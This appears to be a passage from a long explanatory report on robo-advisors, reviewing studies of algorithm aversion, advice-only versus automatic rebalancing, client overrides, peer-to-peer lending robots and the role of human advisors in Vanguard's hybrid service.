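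Reher and Sokolinski also estimated that the new middle-class clients were moderately better off. This estimate is less certain than the finding that they joined, because it depends on a model of what the clients wanted and what they could have achieved on their own. Offering a robo-advisor may also do little by itself to bring people into the market. In Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, it did not raise initial participation.

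The four studies are good evidence that robo-advisors improve badly diversified portfolios, but much weaker evidence that they help the average investor. In India, at least, the people who signed up were better investors than those who didn't, yet the worst-diversified users benefited most, so the people with the most to gain may be among those who never join.

Young Americans are a plausible example. Lin and colleagues found that 82% of investors under 35 owned individual stocks outside their retirement accounts, while only 47% owned mutual funds, and 29% had bought "meme stocks" or other investments that were popular on social media. Many would probably be better off with a robo-advised portfolio, but some chose individual stocks because they wanted something more exciting.

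### Why people refuse an algorithm

Some people have good reasons to decline. They may already own a cheap target-date fund, or have credit-card debt they should pay off first. But people also reject algorithms that would clearly help them.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do, and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People seem to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

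Even the best possible portfolio loses money in some years, so a client who treats every loss as a mistake will soon have a reason to leave a robo-advisor.

In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested a remedy. Participants chose between their own forecasts of students' test scores and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they earned more as a result. Letting them change a forecast by up to two percentile points worked about as well as letting them change it by up to ten.

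If this held for investing, a firm could give clients a small amount of control, attract many more of them and lose little in performance. Some services already do something similar. E-Trade, for example, lets clients move one step up or down its risk scale.

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, tested control in a setting closer to real investing. Their participants traded three invented stocks on an artificial market, three times a day for three weeks, on their own phones or computers. They traded alone in one of the first two weeks, and an algorithm traded for them in the other. They then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third week.

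The experiment had four versions of the algorithm, because the researchers varied two things:

- **Strategy.** The active algorithm estimated how likely each stock was to rise, and traded accordingly. The passive one simply stopped the participant from trading.
- **Control.** Some participants could override the algorithm's decisions, and others couldn't.

The algorithms helped participants avoid the disposition effect, even when they were passive or could be overridden. But most participants still went back to trading alone. Participants were more willing to keep an algorithm they could override, which is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, and they preferred the active version to the passive one.

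Participants' own results mattered more than either feature of the design. People who had done well when trading alone were less likely to keep the algorithm, even though luck explained much of their success. The active algorithm followed the best available strategy but was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. An advantage this small is hard to notice. Over 30 independent decisions, an algorithm that is right 55% of the time has about a 36% chance of being right in half of them or fewer, so many participants must have seen a good algorithm perform poorly.

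As in India, the people who needed help least were the most likely to accept it. Participants with a weaker disposition effect were keener on the algorithm, at least if they had recently traded alone. Gaudeul and Giannetti suggest this is because a good algorithm does the opposite of what a bad trader would do, so it looks most wrong to the people it would help most. Some who refused it wrongly believed they had beaten it, and others didn't want to give up control.

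Letting clients override the algorithm attracts more clients, but it also lets them undo some of the algorithm's good decisions. A firm that wants the best result for all potential clients might reasonably choose a slightly worse algorithm that more people will accept.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. Participants then all received the same advice and could revise their estimates. They changed their estimates more if they thought the advice came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people.

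Two experiments on investing also found little sign of aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2022), Germann and Merkle let participants tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants followed the better returns, with little regard for whether the manager or the algorithm had produced them. After a mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager, although they struggled to tell skill from luck in both cases. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister and colleagues found that people handing over an investment decision liked an algorithm best, followed by finance professionals whose pay depended on the client's result, and then professionals on a fixed payment.

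These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments offered people different alternatives. People who have already decided to let someone else invest their money may prefer an algorithm to a human adviser, especially if they suspect that the adviser is selling something. In a 2015 survey that D'Acunto and colleagues cite, people who chose robo-advisors said that one of their main reasons was not being pushed into products they didn't need. But many people are choosing between the algorithm and themselves, and they rate their own judgement highly. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms shrank when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

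Experience with an algorithm's mistakes also matters. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's mostly hadn't. But this can't be the full explanation, because Germann and Merkle's participants also saw mistakes and didn't hold them against the algorithm in particular.

People are more negative in surveys. Baxter reports that only 7% of British investors in the Avaloq research would be comfortable relying fully on AI for investment advice, while 38% would support a mixture of human advice and AI tools. Answers to a question about "AI" may not predict what people will do when a cheap service with a familiar name offers to manage their savings. The laboratory results may not predict this either, since the experiments involve small sums and don't put anyone's retirement at risk.

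### Explaining the recommendation

If people distrust algorithms because they can't see how the algorithms work, a firm could try explaining its recommendation. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested this on clients of a large French robo-advisor.

The trial covered 4,645 contracts for a tax-efficient savings plan. The algorithm gave each client a risk score from 2 to 10. A score of 2 meant a portfolio with 15% in stocks, and a score of 10 meant one entirely in stocks. Clients could accept the recommended portfolio or open a panel and choose a different one.

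The researchers randomly assigned clients to two groups. For 2,354 contracts, clients saw only the recommendation. For the other 2,291, they also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the score, such as their investment horizon, attitude to risk and likely need for cash.

Clients who saw the chart accepted the recommendation about as often as those who didn't, and they didn't engage measurably more with the platform. With groups of this size, chance could shift the gap in acceptance by up to about three percentage points in either direction, so the trial rules out a large effect but could have missed a small one.

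It also tests only one kind of explanation. The chart showed a client who scored 7 what was typical of all clients with that score, not how her own answers had produced it. A more personal explanation, such as "your score would be 5 if you needed the money in three years", might have worked better.

Every contract in the trial also reached the final stage of signing up, so the results cover people who had more or less decided to join. An explanation might matter more to someone who is still suspicious of the idea.

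Clients on phones accepted the recommendation more often than clients on computers, and first-time users more often than returning ones. The researchers did not assign these conditions at random, so the phone itself may not be the cause. People who want to examine the alternatives may prefer to use a computer.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues measured acceptance, which a firm would want to increase, but a client who accepts more readily isn't necessarily better off. If the questionnaire makes the teacher look less cautious than she is, a good explanation should make her less likely to accept the result. The returning clients who open the panel and choose something safer may be making a mistake or correcting one.

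## Advice the client must approve compared with automatic execution

Market movements soon push a portfolio away from its target. In an advice-only service, the client must approve each correction, while a service with default execution makes the correction unless the client stops it. Both services can use the same algorithm. To find out which leaves clients better off, researchers need to compare people who receive identical advice and differ only in what happens when they do nothing.

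### A market with four assets

Lambrecht and colleagues set up this comparison in May 2022. They recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned them to three groups. The control group invested without help. The advice-only group received a recommended portfolio every week and had to make the trades themselves. In the default-execution group, the algorithm bought the recommended portfolio unless the participant overrode it. Of the recruits, 742 went on to the ten-week market, in groups of 256, 242 and 244.

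Participants each started with £50 of experimental money. Every week they received a reminder and could change their portfolio once. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the value of their portfolios.

Each week, a random draw selected one of three equally likely states, which determined what £1 in each asset became:

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
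|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash during inflation, although few currencies lose value as fast as its 10% a week. B and C break even on average but are extremely risky. Holding equal amounts of B and C lowers the risk without lowering the average return, so every risk-averse participant should do this.

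Nobody should buy D, whatever their appetite for risk, because a mix of A, B and C beats it in every state. £1 divided into 40p of A, 30p of B and 30p of C becomes £1.23, £1.23 or 42p, depending on the state. D can look attractive because, compared with any other single asset, it pays more in two of the three states.

The algorithm also needed a value for each participant's risk aversion, the γ in the portfolio formula. Before the market opened, participants chose one of five lotteries, which ranged from a guaranteed 95p to an even chance of £2.08 or 5p. The researchers used this choice to assign each person a γ between 0 and 3. From week 4, the best portfolio had 93% in A for someone with a γ of 3, 76% for someone with a γ of 0.8, and none for someone with a γ of 0.

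### How the researchers measured losses

Final balances would be a poor measure of success. They depend on luck, and a cautious person may reasonably accept a lower average return. Lambrecht and colleagues instead calculated, for each week, the certainty equivalent of £1 in the participant's portfolio and of £1 in the best portfolio given her γ. They then multiplied the weekly figures together:

loss = £50 × (product of the ten best weekly values − product of the ten actual weekly values)

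Suppose a participant leaves everything in A, the cash option, for ten weeks. Each weekly value is 0.90, so her portfolios are worth £50 × 0.90¹⁰, or £17.43. If she is indifferent to risk, her best weekly value is 1, because B breaks even on average. The best portfolios would be worth £50 to her, so she loses £32.57. If her γ is 3, the best portfolio is nearly all in A, so she loses only about 55p. The average losses therefore combine large losses from inertia with very small ones.

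### What advice and execution each contributed

| | No robo-advisor | Advice only | Default execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Held B and C in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Everything in asset A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Participants without a robo-advisor lost the equivalent of a fifth of their starting money. Advice reduced the average loss by £4.63, and default execution reduced it by a further £2.82. Advice accounts for about 62% of the total reduction of £7.45, and execution for the rest. The margin of error on each average loss is less than £1 either way, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

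Advice kept money out of D nearly as well as execution did, probably because avoiding D requires no action. Execution did better than advice when a good portfolio needed a new trade every week. Participants who received only advice got a reminder and the right answer, but they improved their portfolios in just 40% of weeks.

Failing to rebalance was expensive in this market. For example, a participant with a γ of 0.8 should have 76% in A and 12% each in B and C. After one week in state 1, she has 66% in A, 33% in B and 1% in C. Not rebalancing then lowers her portfolio's certainty equivalent for the following week by about four percentage points.

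The 62:38 split depends on the design of the experiment. In the control and advice-only groups, all the money started in A, so participants who did nothing in the first week stayed in cash. Default execution would probably have added less if advice-only participants had started in the recommended portfolio, or if they could have adopted each recommendation with one click.

Still, the direction of the result agrees with other research. Lambrecht and colleagues compare it with work by Madrian and Shea (2001) and others on US workplace pensions, where many employees stay with the default option. They also cite a field study by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012), in which a bank offered customers portfolio advice. The offer had no significant effect on the customers as a group, although those who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios.

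Many people kept watching an algorithm that acted for them. In the last week, 56% of participants with default execution visited the platform, compared with 42% of those with advice only and 36% of those without a robo-advisor. Perhaps people who had moved everything into cash felt they had nothing left to check. About two thirds of the visitors in the default-execution group were looking at their portfolio or confirming the algorithm's choice, and the rest came to change that choice.

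### When participants overrode the algorithm

If everyone in the default-execution group had left the algorithm alone, their average loss would have been zero, so overrides caused the entire average loss of £2.55. In about 10% of weeks, participants replaced the algorithm's portfolio with one that had a lower certainty equivalent than the portfolio carried over from the previous week.

Some of them thought they were correcting a mistake. One participant wrote to the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would overrule the algorithm until it agreed. The researchers designed D to produce this kind of error, since its weakness shows only when it is compared with a mix of the other assets.

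Other overrides followed losses. In state 3, every asset loses money. The researchers measured each portfolio's distance from the recommended one as the sum of the squared gaps for each asset. In the default-execution group, among participants who held risky assets and visited the platform, this measure was 0.05 higher in the week after state 3. Moving about 16% of the money in the recommended portfolio from one asset to another would produce the same increase. In the advice-only group, bad weeks made no clear difference.

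This analysis was exploratory, and it can't show that people regretted trusting the algorithm, because nobody knows what they would have chosen without it. But the state was random, and a loss didn't change which portfolio was best. Participants who moved away from that portfolio because of a loss were making a mistake, at least by the experiment's definition.

### Alerts in French savings plans

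The best field evidence on advice-only services suggests that clients lose very little by having to approve the advice. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, by Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière, follows employees in French workplace savings plans from January 2016 to June 2021. The asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-advisor to these plans in August 2017. Brière works for Amundi, though she and Bianchi report no material interest in the research.

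An employee who signs up answers a questionnaire and sees the proposed portfolio beside her current one. If she accepts the proposal, the software puts it in place. From then on it trades only with her approval. When her holdings drift past a set threshold, it sends an email suggesting that she log in and review a trade that would return her to the target. Amundi keeps the thresholds confidential. Clients received alerts in 8.6% of the months after they joined.

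To measure the effect of the alerts, the study compared clients with the "robo-curious", employees who started to sign up but then declined the service and so received no alerts. It used a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 175,000 robo-curious employees. Both groups had shown an interest in the robo-advisor, which makes the comparison fairer than one with employees who ignored it. The economists knew the software's rules, so they could work out when each robo-curious employee would have received an alert.

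Large market movements trigger alerts, and they also prompt some people to trade without one. In months when an alert would have gone out, the robo-curious were about 10 percentage points more likely than usual to rebalance. The increase was about 29 points larger for clients who received an alert.

Between the month before an alert and the month after it, clients' share of equities (company shares) moved about 0.6 percentage points closer to its target on average, while the share among the robo-curious moved about four points further away. Some of the robo-curious may have let their portfolios drift, and others may have bought after rises and sold after falls. The alerts therefore mainly stopped clients' portfolios from drifting further.

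On average, clients rebalanced after 44% of alerts. They did so after 48% in normal times but only 22.5% in two periods of falling markets, October to December 2018 and February to March 2020. Rebalancing after a fall means buying more of whatever has just lost money, when many people least want to buy it.

When clients rebalanced, they followed the software's recommendation about 85% of the time, with no clear difference when markets fell. The share of alerts that clients followed can't be calculated by multiplying 44% by 85%, because the 85% covers every month in which a client rebalanced, with or without an alert. But the pattern suggests that frightened clients mostly did nothing and seldom traded against the advice.

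A frightened client who must approve each trade can block it by ignoring an email. If trades execute by default, she has to log in and override the algorithm, as some participants in the British experiment did after a bad week. Default execution therefore protects clients who freeze more than those who panic and intervene, which is one reason firms offer clients a human to talk to.

### What keeping control cost French clients

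From September 2017 to June 2021, clients earned a cumulative 12.61% on average. The study estimates that they would have earned 12.85% if the software had rebalanced their portfolios as soon as it sent each alert.

The 2024 version of the paper puts the yearly cost of control at 0.025% in the introduction and 0.054% in the analysis. The larger figure is probably right, because a gap between 12.61% and 12.85% over less than four years comes to a little under 0.06% a year, and Brière's 2024 slides on *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* give 0.05%. Amundi's *How can human robot interactions benefit financial decision making* repeats the smaller figure, while an earlier summary, TSE's *Do robots help us make better choices?*, puts the cost between 0.04% and 0.1%. On €10,000, these estimates range from €2.50 to €10 a year.

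The average conceals large differences between clients:

| Client's place in the distribution | Effect of automatic rebalancing on yearly return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top 1% (control cost most) | +4.1 |
| Top 5% | +2.9 |
| Top 10% | +0.7 |
| Top 25% | +0.4 |
| Bottom 25% | −0.3 |
| Bottom 10% | −1.0 |
| Bottom 5% | −1.3 |
| Bottom 1% (control paid best) | −8.7 |

At least a quarter of clients earned more than they would have with automatic rebalancing, but much of the variation between clients is probably luck. The calculation uses actual returns in the month after each decision, so a client who ignored an alert just before a further fall appears to have chosen well. Clients' age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation, and market conditions mattered more.

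The difference between clients and the robo-curious was much larger. Clients earned a cumulative 12.61%, compared with 7.03% for the 1,295 robo-curious employees whose equity share was within five percentage points of the software's recommendation when they completed the questionnaire. These employees received no alerts, and the study attributes the gap to the clients' better rebalancing.

This may give the alerts too much credit. The gap is well over one percentage point a year, a large gain from correcting modest drift. Buying after the falls of 2018 and 2020 happened to be profitable, and employees who declined the service may have differed from clients in other ways that affected returns. Comparing clients' actual returns with their simulated returns under automatic rebalancing avoids the problem of differences between the two groups, so the evidence for the small cost of client control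 is stronger than the evidence for the large benefit of alerts.

### Why the two studies disagree

The findings seem to disagree because neglect had different consequences, not because people acted on advice at different rates. Participants who received only advice improved their portfolios in 40% of weeks, and French clients rebalanced after 44% of alerts. The measures aren't identical, but people in both settings apparently neglected their portfolios more than half the time.

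Volatility explains much of this. The recommended portfolio for a participant with a γ of 0.8 had a weekly standard deviation of about 15%, while the French portfolios had an annual standard deviation of about 14%.

The teacher's account shows how little it can cost to leave an ordinary portfolio unbalanced. If 70% in shares is right for her, and shares have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 16%, letting them drift to 74% lowers her certainty equivalent by about 0.006% a year, or 65 cents on $11,400. If her shares doubled in value while her bonds stayed flat, shares would make up 82% of the account, and the yearly cost would still be about 0.05%.

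If the teacher left all her money in cash, she would give up about 1.75% a year in certainty equivalent, roughly 300 times the cost of the four-point drift. Automatic execution is therefore worth most when it moves someone from cash into a sensible portfolio. The French estimate leaves this step out, because everyone it covers had already accepted a plan and the software had put it in place.

This is a serious omission, because many people never get that far. About 92% of the French employees who started the process didn't subscribe. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a British survey in which more than 40% of adults with at least £10,000 available to invest held all of it in cash savings. Some will need the money soon, but others may never have got round to investing it.

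Self-selection matters here too. The French clients had chosen a service that would email them and ask for decisions, so they were probably more willing than most people to respond. An employer that enrolled its whole staff in an advice-only service could expect a weaker response than Amundi got from its volunteers. In the experiment, about three quarters of those recruited took part in the market, and they did not choose between advice and execution.

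The alerts also arrived only when a portfolio had drifted far from its target, and a client who missed one could rebalance the next month with little harm. Participants in the experiment needed to trade every week, so they had far more chances to fail.

Finally, the French study measures only returns, while the experiment also accounts for risk. With 74% in shares, the teacher can expect to earn about 0.2 percentage points a year more than with 70%, so a study of returns would record her neglect as a gain. A certainty equivalent would record it as a small loss, because she bears more risk than she wants.

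The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups of clients. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) uses the French data again to examine who benefited. Employees who held no equities before subscribing raised their equity share by 13.5 percentage points afterward, while those who held 22.5% raised it by 1.3 points. The service also narrowed the gaps in returns between poor and rich investors and between young and old ones.

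But the robo-advisor opened a gap between men's and women's returns, which had been about the same before it arrived. Afterwards, men earned about 0.48 percentage points more. The software takes no account of gender, but it recommended fewer equities to women because their answers suggested less tolerance for risk. Women were also about half as likely as men to subscribe when the software proposed a larger share of equities.

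Default execution might have narrowed this gap, since some women who declined would have stayed with a riskier portfolio if it had been the default. Whether they would have been better off depends on why they declined, which a comparison of returns can't show. If they disliked the risk, they may have been happy to accept a lower return to avoid it.

### The case for making clients approve trades

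Making clients approve trades could be worthwhile if it teaches them something, even if automatic execution earns slightly more. After joining the French service, clients logged in about 0.28 more times per month, compared with an average of about one. In an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Bianchi compares the service's alerts to a fitness tracker, which is useful mainly because it makes people notice their habits. He argues that keeping investors involved has little downside and may make them more capable.

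The study doesn't test whether approving a robo-advisor's suggestions teaches clients about investing, though it is reasonable to hope so. Clients could simply learn to click on the suggestions. The extra trades came from the software's recommendations, and the number of trades clients made on their own hardly changed. Measuring learning would require looking at how clients manage after the alerts stop, or how they handle money the service doesn't cover. Bianchi says that whether the engagement leads to lasting skill remains an open question, and he worries that the benefits may be fragile when markets fall.

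A better argument for approval is that people accept algorithms more readily when they keep some control. If requiring approval costs clients 0.05% a year but attracts twice as many of them, the service may do more good than a fully automatic one. Nobody has tested this in the French plans, because they didn't offer savers a fully automatic version.

### Lenders who turned the robot on and off

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a different kind of control on a large Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform, where individuals lend directly to other individuals and bear the loss if a borrower defaults. In April 2015 the platform launched a free robo-advisor that estimates each loan's risk and bids on loans that suit the lender's preferences. Lenders can turn it on or off at any time and can still choose loans themselves.

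The researchers had the full bidding history of 4,374 randomly selected lenders from January 2015 to June 2016. About 63% of them used the robo-advisor for at least one loan.

When more of the loans the robo-advisor had chosen defaulted in one month, lenders gave it a smaller share of their bids in the next. Defaults from two months earlier had no clear effect, and neither did the robo-advisor's rate of return, although the platform's monthly report showed both defaults and returns. A default is easier to notice than a slightly lower return. After defaults on loans they had picked themselves, lenders relied more on the robo-advisor.

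These reactions were small. The estimates imply that doubling the number of defaults among the robo-advisor's loans lowered its share of the next month's bids by about one percentage point.

Lenders who varied their use of the robo-advisor more also earned lower returns, whether they were mostly increasing or mostly decreasing it. Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be better to let the algorithm do the work. In their example, a lender with more than 350,000 renminbi invested whose use becomes 10% more variable loses about 235 renminbi a year, less than 0.1% of the investment.

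The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Defaults lower a lender's return, and the same study shows that they also prompt her to change how much she uses the robo-advisor. Bad luck alone could therefore make lenders who adjust more look like worse investors. The study also compared lenders with similar characteristics and got the same result, but matching on age or loan size doesn't remove the effect of bad luck.

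The study also estimates that, among otherwise similar lenders, those who gave the robo-advisor a larger share of their bids earned less. If the robo-advisor was no better than the lenders at choosing loans, leaving it on all the time would not have helped them. The study is good evidence that people judge an algorithm by its most recent failures, but it doesn't show how much they lose by doing so.

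### Why clients override

A client may order a sale of shares because she has information the algorithm lacks, because she wants something different from the goal it is optimizing for, or because she is upset about a loss. The firm can't tell which from the order alone.

Suppose the teacher has agreed to buy a flat in six months, but the software is still set to invest for her retirement in 30 years. If she overrides it and moves her deposit into cash, she is correcting an error caused by out-of-date information, and anyone who knew about the flat would make the same change. But people can also be wrong to think the software has made an error, like the participant who was sure that D was the best asset.

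Suppose a client overrides the software because she refuses to own shares in tobacco companies. The software has made no mistake about risk or return, and her override may slightly raise her risk and lower her return. But the money is hers, so a lower return doesn't make the choice a bad one. A study that measures only returns, or assumes clients care only about risk and return, will count her override as a loss.

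A client who sells because her account fell by 15% last month, when nothing else in her life has changed, is reacting to a loss. The experiment gives the clearest evidence of this kind of override, because the researchers knew that a bad week had no bearing on what the participant should do next. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell a reaction to a loss from a good reason to be careful. Some French employees who ignored alerts in March 2020 may have been worried about their jobs. But most of the money was locked up for five years or until retirement, so they had less reason than usual to keep it safe for an emergency.

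An error in the client's details calls for a quick correction to her profile, because if she only overrides a single trade, the software will try to reverse it. A lasting preference, such as avoiding tobacco stocks, works best as a standing restriction. A delay of a few days might help when a client is reacting to losses, since the urge to sell may pass, but it also hurts a client who has a good reason to act quickly.

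Wealthfront's rules already treat some of these cases differently. The teacher can't order individual trades, so she can't sell a fund in a hurry. But she could lower her risk score after a crash, and the software would then sell her shares for her.

### What an override is worth when the algorithm is wrong

Lambrecht and colleagues state that following their algorithm was optimal by construction. It recommended the best portfolio for the γ that a participant's lottery choice implied, and the researchers judged the result by the same γ, so no override could beat it. If a participant chose her lottery carelessly and later overrode the algorithm to get a portfolio she liked better, the researchers counted this as a loss.

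A simple formula shows what the experiment leaves out:

value of overrides = q × h × G − (1 − q) × f × C

- q is how often the algorithm's choice is wrong for the client.
- h is how often the client overrides it when it is wrong.
- G is her average gain from doing so.
- f is how often she overrides it when it is right.
- C is the average cost of those overrides.

In the experiment, q is zero, so the first term disappears and overrides can only do harm. The £2.55 is an estimate of that harm in one very volatile market. We can't infer from it whether clients should be able to override a commercial robo-advisor, which may have measured their attitude to risk wrongly or left out their debts.

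Suppose a client overrides 10% of the algorithm's good choices and half of its bad ones, and that she loses as much by overriding a good choice as she gains by overriding a bad one. Her overrides help on balance if the algorithm is wrong more than about one time in six. If she overrides good and bad choices equally often, they help only if it is wrong more than half the time. Her ability to tell good choices from bad ones therefore matters as much as the quality of the algorithm. The same applies to AI trading agents, whose users must decide which trades to approve.

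Robo-advisors' errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly among clients. If a questionnaire records a person's γ correctly, nearly every rebalancing trade will be sensible and she should let the software make them. If it records 3 instead of 6, as in the earlier example, automatic execution maintains a portfolio that, before fees, is worth no more to her than cash, so an advice-only client who never gets round to accepting the plan is no worse off.

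A client whose portfolio holds too many shares for her may realize it only when markets fall and she sees how much she hates losing money. If she then asks for fewer shares, she is both reacting to a loss and correcting a mistake. A firm that treats every sale after a fall as panic would put her back in the wrong portfolio.

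## What human advisors add to an automated service

When a client asks to hold fewer shares after a market crash, a human advisor can call her to find out whether she is panicking or correcting a mistake. An American study and a German one give a fair idea of what adding a human advisor changes.

### Who does what, and at what price

Vanguard's automated service costs about 0.15% a year without a human advisor (Digital Advisor) and about 0.30% with one (Personal Advisor). Personal Advisor, the hybrid service, requires at least $50,000, so the teacher couldn't join with her $10,000. It managed $456 billion in June 2026, compared with Digital Advisor's $31 billion, according to Vanguard's *Building on our low cost investor first legacy* (2026), though its higher minimum probably explains part of the gap. Fidelity has merged its digital robo-advisor into a hybrid, according to The Wealth Advisor's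 *Vanguard reduces minimum digital robo advisor accounts*.

In Vanguard's hybrid service, the advisor helps the client settle on goals and draws up a plan, and the software manages the money. Clients say they want roughly this split. In a Vanguard survey of more than 1,500 investors who had advisors, respondents saw the advantage of automating jobs such as rebalancing, but most also wanted a personal connection. In a survey reported in Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI*, 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human about their finances, and only 10% would choose an AI tool alone. Even among people who already used a robo-advisor, 88% would consider hiring a human, according to InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid*.

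People can express a preference in a survey without paying for it, but an advisor's time is expensive. At Vanguard's prices, adding a human brings in about $75 a year from a client with $50,000, which pays for little of an advisor's time. Richer clients bring in enough to make the business viable. The average hybrid client in the American study had about $758,000 in the service, which at 0.30% would bring in nearly $2,300 a year.

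### What Vanguard's algorithm decides

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of about 55,000 clients of a large American hybrid service from 2014 to 2018. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, the predecessor of Personal Advisor. Greig works for Vanguard.

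The service had five glide paths but seems to have used mainly two. When the researchers grouped clients by how their share of equities changed, 82.4% fell into one group and 13.5% into a second. A client's age and the market's returns together predicted her returns almost as well as her actual share of equities did. Her attitude to risk therefore seems to have mattered little beyond what her age already implied, whereas at most of the German robo-advisors it was the most important answer. Today, Vanguard's algorithm chooses a path based on the client's age, marital status, expected retirement age and attitude to risk, which she picks from five levels.

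The algorithm also moved clients into Vanguard's own funds. A month before joining, clients held about 85% of their money at the firm in Vanguard products. A year after joining, they held 97.4%, mostly in index funds. The average running cost of the funds they held fell from about 0.21% a year to 0.09%. Under the current terms, Vanguard reduces a client's advisory fee by whatever it earns from the funds she holds, which removes some of the reason to favour its more profitable funds.

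### Comparing advisors with each other

The best way to learn what a human advisor adds would be to give some clients an advisor and others none. Everyone in Vanguard's hybrid service had access to one, so Greig and colleagues compared advisors with each other. Clients with larger accounts had their own advisor, whom Vanguard assigned without considering who would suit the client. A new client booked a first call and got an advisor who was free at that time and had room for more clients.

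This is close to a random draw. Clients of different advisors had similar wealth, investments and past returns. They differed slightly in age, sex and years with the firm, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

The researchers judged advisors by client retention rather than investment returns, because the algorithm produces the returns. For each client, they calculated the share of her advisor's other clients who stayed with the service, which kept her own decision from affecting the advisor's score. They called the advisors in the top half "high-retention" and the rest "low-retention".

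Most clients stayed in the service whoever advised them, but those with high-retention advisors were about 25% less likely to quit at any given time. After one year, 96.2% of them were still in the service, compared with 95.5% of other clients. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%.

The gap was wider after poor returns:

| Client's portfolio | Monthly quit rate, high-retention advisor | Monthly quit rate, low-retention advisor |
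|---|---|---|
| Positive average return since joining | 0.33% | 0.44% |
| Negative average return since joining | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Gain last month | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Loss last month | 0.35% | 0.58% |

A single losing month made clients of low-retention advisors noticeably more likely to quit and had almost no effect on clients of high-retention ones.

The advisors who kept more of their clients did not do so by choosing better portfolios for them. Once the researchers had accounted for a client's age or share of equities, her advisor's identity explained almost none of the remaining variation in returns. This comparison could miss a correction that all advisors made equally often, such as fixing an obviously wrong retirement date.

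### What the high-retention advisors did differently

Vanguard logged every meeting, and its high-retention advisors spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisors. The extra time came from meetings advisors arranged themselves, beyond the regular check-ins the firm required. In bad markets, low-retention advisors spent more time with their clients than high-retention advisors did. Greig and colleagues think this extra attention came too late, because high-retention advisors had already built their clients' confidence in normal times.

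Clients of low-retention advisors also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401, perhaps looking for explanations their advisors hadn't given them. When they quit, they more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods, while clients who left high-retention advisors more often mentioned cost or performance. A conversation may therefore work where a bar chart failed in the French trial of explanations.

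The evidence about meetings is weaker than the evidence about retention. Vanguard assigned advisors nearly at random, but the advisors chose how often to call. Those who called more may also have been warmer or better at explaining, so a firm that ordered 18 more minutes of meetings a year might gain nothing.

### A model of quitting

Greig and colleagues describe the client as someone who keeps asking whether the service is worth staying in. She doesn't know how much better the algorithm will do than her alternative, so she starts with a guess and revises it as returns come in. In the simple version in the 2023 draft, slightly rearranged here, she quits when:

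φ + ξ ≥ (1 − k)m₀ + ky

- φ is her disutility, the extra return she needs before she will put up with an algorithm managing her money.
- m₀ is the extra return she expected at the start. It is low if she is pessimistic.
- y is the extra return she has actually seen.
- k is the weight she puts on what she has seen. It equals τy/(τ₀ + τy), where τ₀ measures how sure she was of her first guess and τy how informative the returns are. The more uncertain she was, the higher k is.
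- ξ is a random shock that covers everything else.

Suppose a client needs to earn 1% more than her alternative to put up with the service. She expected to earn 3% more, but she earns 5% less. Ignoring the random shock, she updates her estimate by giving the new result a weight of k. If she was fairly sure of her guess and k is 0.2, her new estimate is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4%, which is above 1%, so she stays. If she was less sure and k is 0.4, it is −0.2% and she quits. An advisor could have kept her without changing her returns, by making her more confident at the start, raising her expectations or making the service more pleasant to use.

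In the 2025 paper, the researchers fitted a fuller model to the share of clients who remained in each of the first 15 months. They assumed that every client started with accurate expectations of the service's returns, so the model can't show whether advisors also help by correcting pessimism. They also allowed for clients who enjoy being in the service.

On these estimates, a client with a high-retention advisor joined with as much confidence as if she had already seen about 20 years of the service's returns, compared with about 12 years for a client with a low-retention advisor. She also got more out of simply being in the service, equivalent to an extra return of 0.3% a year.

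Greig and colleagues calculate that a client with a low-retention advisor would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of her wealth to be as well off as a client with a high-retention advisor. Matching the high-retention advisor's effect on confidence alone would be worth 0.4% of her wealth, and matching the extra enjoyment alone 8.9%.

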